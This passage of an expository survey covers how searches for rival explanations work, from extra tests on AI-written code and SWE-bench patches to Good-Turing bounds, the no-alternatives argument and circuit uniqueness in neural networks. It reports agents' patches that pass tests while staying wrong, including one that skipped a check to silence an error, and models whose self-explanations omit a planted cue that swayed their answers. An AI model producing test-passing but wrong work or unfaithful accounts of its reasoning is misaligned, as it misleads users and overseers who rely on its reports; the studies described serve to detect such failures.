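A new test also needs a correct expected output. Engineers often get it by running the original program, which works only if the original is right. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that expected outputs copied from a faulty program can make tests enforce the behaviour that a repair needs to change.

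### Extra tests for AI-written code

Tests are also the usual way to grade code written by AI, and several groups have added tests to existing benchmarks to see how many accepted answers were wrong. In 2023, the standard benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764.1. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and the largest relative drop among the 26 models tested was 28.9%.

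One task asks for a sorted list of the numbers that two lists share. ChatGPT's function sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a Python "set", which may not keep its members in order. The function passed the original tests but failed when both lists were 6, 8, 1. These lists are shorter than the four-number lists in some of the tests it had passed, which is consistent with the small-scope hypothesis. The range of numbers searched also matters. In the standard version of Python, a set of numbers between 0 and 7 happens to come out in ascending order, so even an exhaustive search limited to those numbers would have missed the fault.

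Liu and colleagues also looked for a smaller set of tests that would work almost as well. They used the greedy rule to choose tests that together covered every branch of the code, killed every mutant, or caught every wrong program, written by other models, that the full set caught.

| Tests kept | Average per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Added to cover branches | 11.3 | 86.0% |
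| Added to kill mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Added to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Added for all three reasons | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| All tests | 764.1 | 76.2% |

About six or seven well-chosen extra tests per task caught most of the wrong programs that 750 caught. Choosing tests that caught other models' wrong programs worked better than choosing tests that caught mutants, though it also led to slightly more tests. Models' mistakes probably differ from the small edits that produce mutants.

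### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

SWE-bench uses larger and more realistic tasks. An AI agent receives a report of a problem in an open-source Python project and writes a patch, a change to the project's code. The benchmark then runs tests associated with the developers' fix, the reference patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed for their fix, and 68 of the patches failed when Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests. They then had a language model try to write tests on which each patch behaved differently from the reference patch, and it succeeded for 260 of the 877.

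In one case, a geometry program gave a false error about imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. An agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. This removed the error, so the patch passed, but the program now also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

A patch that differs from the reference patch is not always wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often cases where the problem report leaves several behaviours open.

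*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were too weak. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original ones. For one task, the original tests covered only data in which both x and y had missing values, and a patch that passed them failed when only x had them. It also found 79 wrong passes caused by errors in the program that read the test logs. Extra tests can't correct such passes if the program misreads their results too.

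*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches more thoroughly, in two stages. It first adds tests for code that the existing tests never run. It then asks a language model for faulty patches that pass the original tests, and writes further tests to reject any that also pass the added ones. Unlike ordinary mutants, these patches are meant to resemble mistakes an agent might make. The second stage raised the number of tasks on which the new tests rejected at least one agent's patch from 198 to 251. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

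On 53 tasks, some of the new tests enforced details of the reference patch that a correct alternative need not share. The researchers revised or removed those tests before calculating the final figures.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the benchmark's tests on 85.0% of the tasks. For each passing patch, language models acting as auditors then tried to write a test that the patch would fail and the reference patch would pass. The score fell to 58.2% when it included only the patches for which the auditors found no such test.

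| Search | Passing patches examined | Patches it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All the developers' tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 68 |
| Tests for differences from the reference (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 260 |
| *UTBoost* | 11,041 | 105 |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | 2,184 |
| Auditors in *SWE-Proof* | 425 | 134 |

The later of the two searches of the same 11,041 patches rejected about 20 times as many as the earlier one, so surviving the earlier search was weak evidence that a patch was right. The auditors in *SWE-Proof* flagged nearly a third of the patches they examined, but some of those may be acceptable alternatives, like some of Wang and colleagues' undecided cases. Wu and colleagues make the corresponding point about searches that fail. In an older study, a program looked for inputs that would expose 79 suspect patches. It found them for 39 and left the other 40 undecided.

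Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the harder SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, in some cases because the tests required details that the task never mentioned. AI investigators flagged tests that checked too little in 4.1% of tasks, while human engineers flagged them in 9.4%, so here too the count depended on who was searching.

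Ma and colleagues wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks so that a proof checker could establish that code is correct for every input a specification covers, not just the tested ones. Given the specification, Claude Opus 4.8 produced code that passed both the proof check and the benchmark's tests on about 94% of tasks. The proofs still assume that the researchers' summaries of existing functions called by the new code are accurate, and that the Python patch behaves like the version the checker verified. The researchers could only test these assumptions, not prove them.

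The specification also has to cover all the required behaviour. When the model wrote its own specifications, only about 56% passed an audit by other language models. The most common fault was covering only part of the required behaviour, which left the rest unconstrained.

### Comparison with the uniqueness audit

Of these methods, mutation testing most resembles a uniqueness audit such as Batzoglou's, because it searches among alternative programs. The others mostly look for a run, arrangement or input that exposes a fault.

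| Method | What it searches | What it limits | What a clean result supports | What would turn it into a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | Runs of a known system | Number of steps or loop repetitions | No run within the limit breaks the rule, if the model of the surroundings is right | Reaching a completeness threshold, a successful induction, or a check that every loop finished |
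| Alloy | Arrangements of objects that a design allows | Number of objects of each kind | No counterexample exists within the scope | A proof that the scope is good enough |
| Mutation testing | Altered versions of a program | Kinds and number of changes | The tests kill every non-equivalent mutant that the tool made | Operators that produce every behaviour in a stated class, which would prove uniqueness in that class but not correctness |
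| Extra tests for AI-written code | Inputs on which a patch might fail | Number and variety of tests | The patch gives the expected results on those tests | A proof that the patch meets a complete and correct specification |
| Uniqueness audit | Mechanisms that fit the evidence | Formula length, time and number of simultaneous changes | The search found no rival within its limits | A complete search of a stated class |

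One way to make a uniqueness audit complete is to raise the limit on formula length until the search includes every possible behaviour. This is far from feasible for ReplaySCM's largest ordered problems. The last variable's table has 512 rows, so there are 2⁵¹² possible rules for that variable. Formulas are built from 14 distinct symbols (nine variables and five operators), and fewer than 2⁵¹¹ formulas have 134 symbols or fewer. Some rules therefore need at least 135 symbols, whereas Batzoglou's search stopped at 10.

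A much shorter search could still be complete for a particular set of evidence if someone proved that whenever any rival fits the evidence, a short one does too. That would be the closest equivalent of a completeness threshold, since it would guarantee that the search finds at least one rival if any exist, though not necessarily all of them.

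## How much a search that finds nothing shows

Unless we can prove that a search would have found any rival mechanism that existed, finding none is evidence of uniqueness but not proof. The evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to find an existing rival. Statisticians can calculate this likelihood for simple kinds of search, but philosophers of science have argued for decades about the general case.

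### Empty trials and random checks

Suppose an investigator runs a search 100 times, independently, and never finds a rival. If each run had a probability p of finding one, all 100 would fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once p exceeds 2.95%, so the investigator can put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on p. For n runs, the bound is close to 3/n.

The bound applies to the success rate of that kind of search, not to the number of rivals. A program that tries only formulas of up to five symbols will never find a six-symbol rival, however many times it runs. The runs must also be fresh and independent. Repeating a search after new experiments have ruled out everything it found does not count. None of the 328 language-model answers that fit the data in Batzoglou's final audit was a rival, but the resulting bound of 0.9% is too low because the answers were not independent: nine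 models answered the same 100 problems.

If a proposed mechanism is wrong in a share r of cases, n random checks all miss the error with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). Reducing this probability to b takes about ln(1/b)/r checks.

| Share of cases in which the mechanism is wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 | 31 |
| 5% | 60 | 92 |
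| 1% | 300 | 461 |
| 0.2% | 1,498 | 2,303 |

Khanzadeh and colleagues used twenty checks to expose void certificates, but twenty checks reliably catch only frequent errors. The wrong formulas that survived Roy and Huang's random tests failed on at most about 0.2% of runs, so reliably catching even those that failed most often would have taken about 1,500 tests.

### Estimating what a search has missed

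When a search finds things, how often it finds each one is a clue to how much it has missed. Software testers use this in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. In an example from Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018), a fuzzer has run for 24 hours without a crash but found a new path through the program only a few seconds ago. Böhme treats the paths as species and estimates the probability that the next input will follow a new path.

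I. J. Good and Alan Turing's estimate of the probability that the next input takes a new path is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. The estimate treats each input in turn as if it came after all the others. Its path would then be new only if no other input took it. If a million inputs include 50 such paths, the probability that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in a million, and the fuzzer should need about 20,000 more inputs to find one. If every undiscovered crash lies on a new path, the probability that the next input causes a crash is also at most about 50 in a million.

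A simpler estimate uses only the time since the last discovery, but it changes abruptly whenever the search finds a new path. *STADS* reports that even taking the median over the last 11 discoveries is unreliable.

The Good-Turing estimate describes what would happen if the same kind of search continued. Böhme's roadmap, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), therefore applies it only to the risk from an attacker who has no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. Similarly, a hundred runs of one language model are a poor guide to which rivals a stronger model would find. If a search has found no rivals, the Good-Turing estimate is zero however short the search was, so the 3/n bound is more useful.

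Capture-recapture estimates how many rival mechanisms remain unfound by comparing the results of two searches. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish appear in the next. Suppose one searcher finds 20 rivals and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second searcher found half of the first searcher's rivals. If it also found half of all rivals, the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the searchers found 25 different rivals, so about 5 remain unfound.

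This assumes that the second searcher is no more likely to find the rivals the first one found than to find the others. Searchers that work in similar ways tend to find the same easy rivals, so their results overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 rivals, and each searcher has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. On average, each searcher finds 24 rivals, with 13.6 in common, which gives an estimate of only about 42. If neither searcher could ever find the hard ones, the estimate would be 20 however many hard ones there were.

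ReplaySCM allows a rough check of capture-recapture. In the original version of its 100 matched ordered problems, language models found rivals for 62 problems and conventional programs for 42, with 28 in common. The estimated number of ambiguous problems is therefore 62 × 42 / 28 = 93. When asked directly for a rival, GPT-5.4 produced one for 96. The estimate was slightly low, but much closer than the 76 problems for which the two groups had found rivals. Language models and conventional programs search in different ways, which probably helped. Two similar language models might have given a much lower estimate.

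### Explanations nobody has thought of

When every explanation under consideration is wrong, philosophers call the set a bad lot. Bas van Fraassen used this possibility in 1989 to criticise inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) restate the objection in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*. Even if the best possible explanation were always true, people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of, so they need a further premise to conclude that the best of those is true.

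A void certificate is what an investigator can get from a bad lot.

Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, divides the replies into two groups. Some philosophers concede that the inference needs reformulating, while others argue that the objection is fallacious, incoherent or misguided. One argument in the second group is that every form of inference can go wrong if its starting points are bad, so the problem is not special to this one.

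In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey (2024) reformulates inference to the best explanation so that a person must first have certain justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations. This restricts the inference to a fairly late stage of inquiry, when people already know a good deal about the subject. An investigator who uses the refinement loop could adopt the same rule and draw no conclusions from a sole surviving candidate until there were good reasons for the choice of candidate class, but the rule doesn't supply those reasons.

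Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* challenges eliminative inference, which means accepting a hypothesis because all its competitors have failed. Konstantinou (2022), in a seminar handout on Stanford's "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives", traces this challenge to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, so today's scientists are probably failing too. In 1850, nobody had thought of general relativity, although it fits the astronomical evidence that then supported Newton's theory.

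The pessimistic induction, an older argument, holds that today's successful theories are probably false because many successful past theories were false. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, argues that Stanford's version goes deeper because it also explains why science falls short.

Critics have questioned whether the historical record supports so general a conclusion, since individual scientists may miss an alternative that the scientific community as a whole would find. Ruhmkorff, in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, rejects two answers to this criticism and concludes that Stanford has not shown that present and future theories are likely to have unconceived rivals. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* asks what counts as failing to conceive a "relevant" theory. For mechanisms, the definition of a rival answers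 this question within the candidate class, but Stanford is mainly concerned with theories that nobody would have put in the class.

Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that how likely scientists are to have missed alternatives depends on social and historical factors, including how scientific communities work and how much time has passed since the theory appeared. This fits the arithmetic of capture-recapture, since a thousand researchers with the same training and assumptions may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent searches.

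### The no-alternatives argument

A failed search for alternatives can still raise the probability of a theory. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove this under fairly weak conditions in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They had in mind theories such as string theory, which physicists can't test with present equipment but some trust partly because they have found no good alternative.

The theorem is about whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Empirical adequacy is a weaker claim than truth. An alternative theory has to meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the same data and make different predictions about some future experiments. Changing the value of a parameter does not count as a new theory.

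The reasoning has two steps. A failed search makes it more likely that there are few alternatives, and having few alternatives makes it more likely that the theory is adequate. Dawid and colleagues assume that:

1. For someone who already knew the number of alternatives, learning that the search had failed would not change the theory's probability.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem, which here includes the researchers' ability and resources.
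3. Having more alternatives never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes both failure and adequacy strictly more likely.

Let T mean that the theory is adequate and F that the search failed. Let yᵢ be the probability of exactly i alternatives, dⱼ the probability of difficulty j, tᵢ the probability of T given i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the probability of F given i alternatives and difficulty j. Dawid and colleagues show that

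P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ),

where the sum covers every i, k and j. If i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, and if i is larger, neither can be positive. Each product is therefore at least zero, and the fifth condition makes at least one of them positive. It follows that P(T | F) is greater than P(T), so the failed search supports the theory. Frederik Herzberg, in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proves the result without the second condition.

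The result also holds for people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it. If they are certain, the failed search provides no support. The rule for counting alternatives therefore matters, because the number would be infinite if every small variation on a theory counted separately.

The size of the increase depends on how hard the alternatives are to find. Suppose a theory has either no alternatives or four, with equal probability. If it has none, it is certainly adequate, and if it has four, it has a 20% chance of being the adequate one. Before the search, the theory therefore has a 60% chance of being adequate. When there are four alternatives, the search misses them all 10% of the time if they are easy to find and 90% if they are hard to find.

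| What the researchers know about the problem | Theory's probability before the search | After a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| It is easy | 60% | 93% |
| It is hard | 60% | 62% |
| It is equally likely to be easy or hard | 60% | 73% |

In the last case, the failure also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 63%, a slightly larger proportional increase than the theory's. A failed search can be better evidence that the problem is too difficult for current science than that the theory is adequate, a weakness Dawid and colleagues acknowledge.

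An investigator can measure how good a search for rival mechanisms is by running it on systems known to have rivals and counting how often it finds one. The result can be too favourable if any undiscovered rivals to the proposed mechanism are harder to find than those in the test.

### Objections to the no-alternatives argument

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the theorem can't guarantee more than a negligible increase, like the rise from 60% to 62%. A large increase requires suitable initial probabilities for the number of alternatives, which Menon argues are implausibly contrived. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that such probabilities are plausible in a research field with a history of success.

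In a reply, van Basshuysen (2015) raises a more basic objection. The proof assumes that a theory's probability depends on how many alternatives it has. Someone who accepts only empirical evidence has no reason to grant this, so the argument begs the question. Scientists do not choose theories at random, so giving every theory an equal chance would not justify the assumption.

Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten hypotheses each have a probability of 10%, and the first five all imply a background claim, which therefore has a probability of 50%. Ruling out the first hypothesis lowers the probability of the background claim to 44%. Van Basshuysen then lowers the probability of each of the other four hypotheses that imply it to about 9.9%, so they become less likely even though they have one fewer competitor.

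This counts the same information twice. Ruling out the first hypothesis raises each of the other nine to 11.1%, and the background claim's fall to 44% is already part of that calculation. (Van Basshuysen's final probabilities add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Still, as the example suggests, it matters why an alternative was ruled out. If an experiment refutes one hypothesis by casting doubt on an assumption that others share, those others should become less likely too, which a count of the remaining hypotheses would not show.

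Whether researchers find alternatives also depends on the conditions they impose. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, notes that string theorists see their theory as the only serious way to unify gravity with the other forces. But the physicist Carlo Rovelli points out that researchers in loop quantum gravity, a competing approach, regard their theory as the "only game in town", given their own assumptions. Both groups may be right about what follows from their assumptions, but neither can use the absence of alternatives to show that its assumptions are correct.

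Some conditions placed on rival theories may have little to do with whether a theory is right. Supporters of MOND, which modifies Newton's dynamics, have defended it against the standard model of cosmology. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) reconstruct part of this defence as a no-alternatives argument that relies on criteria such as falsifiability, and conclude that the argument lacks a sufficient foundation. A limit on formula length needs the same scrutiny. If an investigator has no reason to think that the true mechanism is short, the absence of short rivals is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

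Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, says that the argument needs support from at least one of two other arguments. One is that similar theories in the field have usually succeeded when scientists tested them. The other is that the theory has turned out to explain things it was not designed to explain. Dawid adds that no theory in any science has ever been conclusively confirmed without empirical evidence.

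The Higgs mechanism, which explains how some elementary particles get their mass, is a favourable case. According to Dawid and colleagues, physicists had argued since the 1980s that it had no alternative, and so expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of it, which it did in 2012. The physicists had much less trust in any particular version of the mechanism. Wolf considers it premature to make the same argument for cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, because inflation still has viable competitors.

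Searches for faulty SWE-bench patches have a worse record, since a later search found many that an earlier one had missed. If such a search finds nothing, that should only slightly raise confidence that the patches are correct.

### When a successful search is the evidence

Computational identifiability, which Bynum and colleagues proposed in June 2026, relies on a search that succeeds. Once the search finds an estimator that seems accurate enough, anyone can test it on new models drawn from the prior. If it came within the tolerance for all of 1,000 such models, its failure rate would be at most about 0.3% by the 3/n bound, though only for models from the same distribution.

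One of Bynum and colleagues' experiments illustrates how a failed search for an estimator can mislead. The task was to estimate a treatment's effect on individuals, and this effect depended partly on a hidden variable. The data included simulated copies of individuals under the opposite treatment, with the hidden variable unchanged. A type of neural network that averaged the data into a single summary explained only 47% of the variation in individual effects, while a type that could match individuals with their copies explained 89%. Someone who had tried only the first network might have concluded that the data were inadequate.

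Increasing the dataset from 100 to 1,000 points maintained or improved estimates of average effects, but sometimes made estimates of individual effects substantially worse. In principle, extra data can't make a query less identifiable, since an estimator could ignore them, so the drop in performance came from the search.

In an experiment with a hidden common cause, adding some interventional data to the observations improved the estimates. But replacing all the observations with interventional data made the estimates worse than using observations alone, because those interventions set the treatment to a different range of values from the one in the query.

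An investigator can search for both a rival mechanism and a reliable estimator on the same problem. Finding a rival proves that the data don't determine the mechanism. A reliable estimator shows that the data are enough to answer a particular query for most models in the prior. Both searches can succeed, for example if the rival gives the same answer to that query or has a very low prior probability. If both fail, the investigator still doesn't know whether the data determine the answer.

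## Rival explanations of trained neural networks

Researchers can read every weight in a trained neural network, record every activation (the number a neuron produces on a given input) and set any activation by hand. They therefore already have the exact rule that turns inputs into outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want a shorter explanation of what algorithm the network runs and which parts carry it out. Many such explanations can fit the same network, even when researchers can inspect all of it, just as many networks can fit the same dataset.

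### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the two usual ways of building an explanation of a neural network. They trained networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively, including one that computes XOR from two inputs using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The first way starts with a circuit, which is a subset of the network's neurons and connections. Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside the circuit and called the circuit perfect if it still gave the right answer on all the validation data. Then, for each neuron, they looked for a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations.

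In the second way, the researchers start with an algorithm, written as a formula, and look for neurons that carry its intermediate results. They test for these with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, overwrite some neurons with the activations they had on another input, and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts.

The xor network had 85 perfect circuits. They averaged about 536 gate-by-gate readings each, 45,543 in total. For the second way, the researchers tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 ways of locating them in its neurons that passed every interchange test.

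The number of readings is large partly because a gate has only two output values, while a neuron has many. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if activations above 0.3 count as 1, but it computes "and" if the threshold is 0.7 instead.

Rival explanations can also fit because normal runs don't produce every combination of a neuron's inputs. In a second xor network, described in the paper's appendix, one neuron receives signals from two others that compute "not both" and "neither". "Neither" is never 1 when "not both" is 0, so normal runs can't show how the neuron responds to that combination. It could be an "or" gate or a copy of "not both". An interchange intervention can test the missing case by taking the "not both" activation from a run where both inputs are 1 and inserting it into a run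 where both are 0.

Far fewer explanations passed the interchange tests. The second network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings, but only 4 of the 56 xor formulas fitted it, in a total of 12 locations. The comparison is rough because the two searches count different things.

The count falls further, from 12 to six, if explanations that differ only in their labels count as one. Six of the 12 are the other six with 0 and 1 swapped, so a neuron labelled "and" in one is labelled "not both" in its counterpart. Of the remaining six, two use a pair of neurons from the first hidden layer, and four use all three neurons in that layer plus one from the second. The shorter explanations may describe part of the same mechanism as the longer ones.

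Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. The circuit test checks only whether a set of neurons can compute xor alone, and several sets can do so. Their explanations contradict each other only if each is presented as the one the network uses.

### Size, training and task

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count on many networks while changing their size and training.

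| Change | Explanations that start with a circuit | Explanations that start with an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Widening the hidden layers from 2 neurons to 5 | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Training on several gates at once | Fell, up to four gates | Fell, up to four gates |
| Adding noise to the training inputs | Average rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
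| Showing some inputs more often than others | Rose | No significant change |

Noise nearly halved the number of perfect circuits but multiplied the number of interpretations of each one by about seven. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit. Some networks with random weights computed a logic gate without any training, and they also had several explanations, so the ambiguity does not come from training alone.

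No network in the size experiment had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for an algorithm. The true circuit counts are higher than those in the table because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra neuron justifies rejecting an entirely different explanation.

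The researchers could not enumerate the circuits of a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, but they enumerated those in its last few layers and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, studied which conditions produce equivalent circuits in similar networks. Wider hidden layers again produced significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections had only a weak association with uniqueness, but task complexity was a strong predictor. As tasks became simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits.

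### Tests that separate subcircuits

One way to choose between perfect circuits is to try them on more inputs. Researchers did this with small xor networks in a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, which includes *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*. They added noise to the four standard inputs, then tried inputs far outside the training range, such as the pair 0 and 10, for which the answer should still be 1. The two best subcircuits, numbers 34 and 44, remained effectively tied.

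The same tests on a network trained without noise showed clearer differences between subcircuits, but different tests favoured different subcircuits. Subcircuit 44 did better with noise than subcircuit 47, which did better on the distant inputs. Some subcircuits outperformed the full network. Training on four points had left the network's behaviour on other inputs largely to chance, so a subcircuit that behaved differently from the network on those inputs was not necessarily a worse explanation of how the network computes xor.

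Interventions on neurons shared by the full network and the subcircuit helped a little, with subcircuit 34 following the network's output slightly more closely than subcircuit 44. More extreme changes were uninformative. Most subcircuits passed, probably because this type of neuron barely responds to further change once its input is large.

The researchers swapped activations between a "clean" run on one input and a "corrupted" run on another, and calculated four scores. One explanation did clearly better than its rivals.

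| Score | Starting run | Activations they replaced | A good subcircuit's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | The subcircuit's, with clean ones | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | Clean | The subcircuit's, with corrupted ones | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | Those in the rest of the network, with clean ones | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | Clean | Those in the rest of the network, with corrupted ones | The clean output remains |

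Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only subcircuit 34 had the highest scores for completeness and independence. Those two scores depend on changes outside the subcircuit, so they can show whether other parts of the network also contribute to the answer, which can't be learned by running the subcircuit by itself.

The success was limited to choosing the neurons, because versions of number 34 with the same neurons but different connections all scored the same. The comparison also used only four inputs to one tiny network, so it is weak evidence that these scores would single out a circuit elsewhere.

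### Rival circuits in language models

In a language model, the parts of a circuit are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons called MLPs. An edge carries the output of one part to another. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has about 32,500 edges when divided this way, far too many to check every subset.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched GPT-2 for rival explanations. Their method finds a small set of edges that can do a task with all other edges switched off, then searches again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. This second search resembles the search for a rival in the refinement loop.

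The main task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is Anna. The search found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, and both always ranked the right name above the other. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no single privileged mechanism, and they give a theoretical reason to expect this. If each edge adds a small amount to the model's preference for one name, there are so many possible sets of edges that different sets must often produce nearly the same total.

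The few edges that the circuits share are still important. Deleting the first circuit from GPT-2 left 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, but accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly the same as guessing. In a larger search, 20 circuits together used 7,382 different edges but shared only 11. Those 11 edges alone were enough to get more than 90% of the answers right.

Just three connections, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, scored 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, their search found no circuit that did the whole task well. It did find good circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately, so they argue that no component is indispensable. The results also fit the more modest conclusion that each pattern has alternative circuits but both normally rely on the same short path.

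Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits that look different do different things. They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of unrelated words followed by a repeat of the first few, and the task was to predict the next word in the repeated list. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control group. They extracted three circuits per group from each model, 75 in total.

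The extraction method removes an edge if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely affects the output. If two edges carry the same information, the method can remove either one but must then keep the other. Small differences in the prompts can therefore change which edges the method keeps.

The circuits did differ between bands. In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average and circuits from different bands by 36.6%, a small but statistically reliable difference. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in every model except the smallest. Someone who looked only at structure might have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

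To test this, the researchers took the edges that all five groups shared and added the edges found in only one group. The added edges improved accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on the group they came from. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. The structural differences are therefore weak evidence about how the models handle word frequency.

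A test that never detects a difference would give the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two different rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Their method correctly detected that the two rules relied on different parts. It could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than 1 to 3 percentage points in the Pythia models, and it did not examine differences between word positions or within a single component.

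The study also found that a lenient test can make a poor circuit look good. Many researchers keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the extraction method rejected. This practice raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Both studies show the weakness of comparing circuits by counting shared edges, which is a little like comparing the text of two formulas. Chen and colleagues' circuits shared few edges, but those edges accounted for much of what the circuits did. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits, many of the edges that differed were interchangeable.

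### A control without the claimed variable

An explanation may also claim that a network uses a particular piece of information. Altering that information inside the network and seeing the output change is not enough to confirm the claim, because any change of similar size might have had the same effect. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes comparing each such intervention with a matched one that does not target that information.

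The paper applies this standard to language models' explanations of their own answers. Before each multiple-choice question, the model read "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they chose X, the models cited the expert in at most 6.4% of cases. The computation that produced the explanation may have ignored the cue or used it without mentioning it.

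Eftekharizadeh tried three common kinds of evidence that a model uses a variable:

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Initial result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | They had 2.4 times the effect of random components of the same kind | The ratio was 1.85 on other questions, below the required 2 |
| Copying activations from the answering stage changes the explanation stage | A change of 0.194 | Activations from a run with a different cue produced a change of 0.189 |
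| Removing a pattern of activations that encodes the cue changes the explanation stage | 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the cue | A pattern fitted to scrambled cue labels had 61% to 76% of that effect |

The last row comes from Llama-3.2-3B, which had the largest effect of this kind. The pattern predicted the cue very accurately, and removing it had more effect than removing a random pattern with similar statistical properties. That comparison alone would have suggested that the explanation used the cue. A pattern fitted the same way to scrambled labels showed how much of the effect the fitting procedure could produce without information about the cue. The standard requires this share to be below half, with 95% confidence.

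A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one test. However, the intervention on the cue changed the model's activations about 3 times as much as the scrambled-label control did and about 12 times as much as the random control did, which might explain its larger effect. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, and the model may have responded to that agreement rather than to the cue.

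When explaining themselves, the other models may have used the cue through a route that the experiments did not test, so Eftekharizadeh does not conclude that they ignored it.

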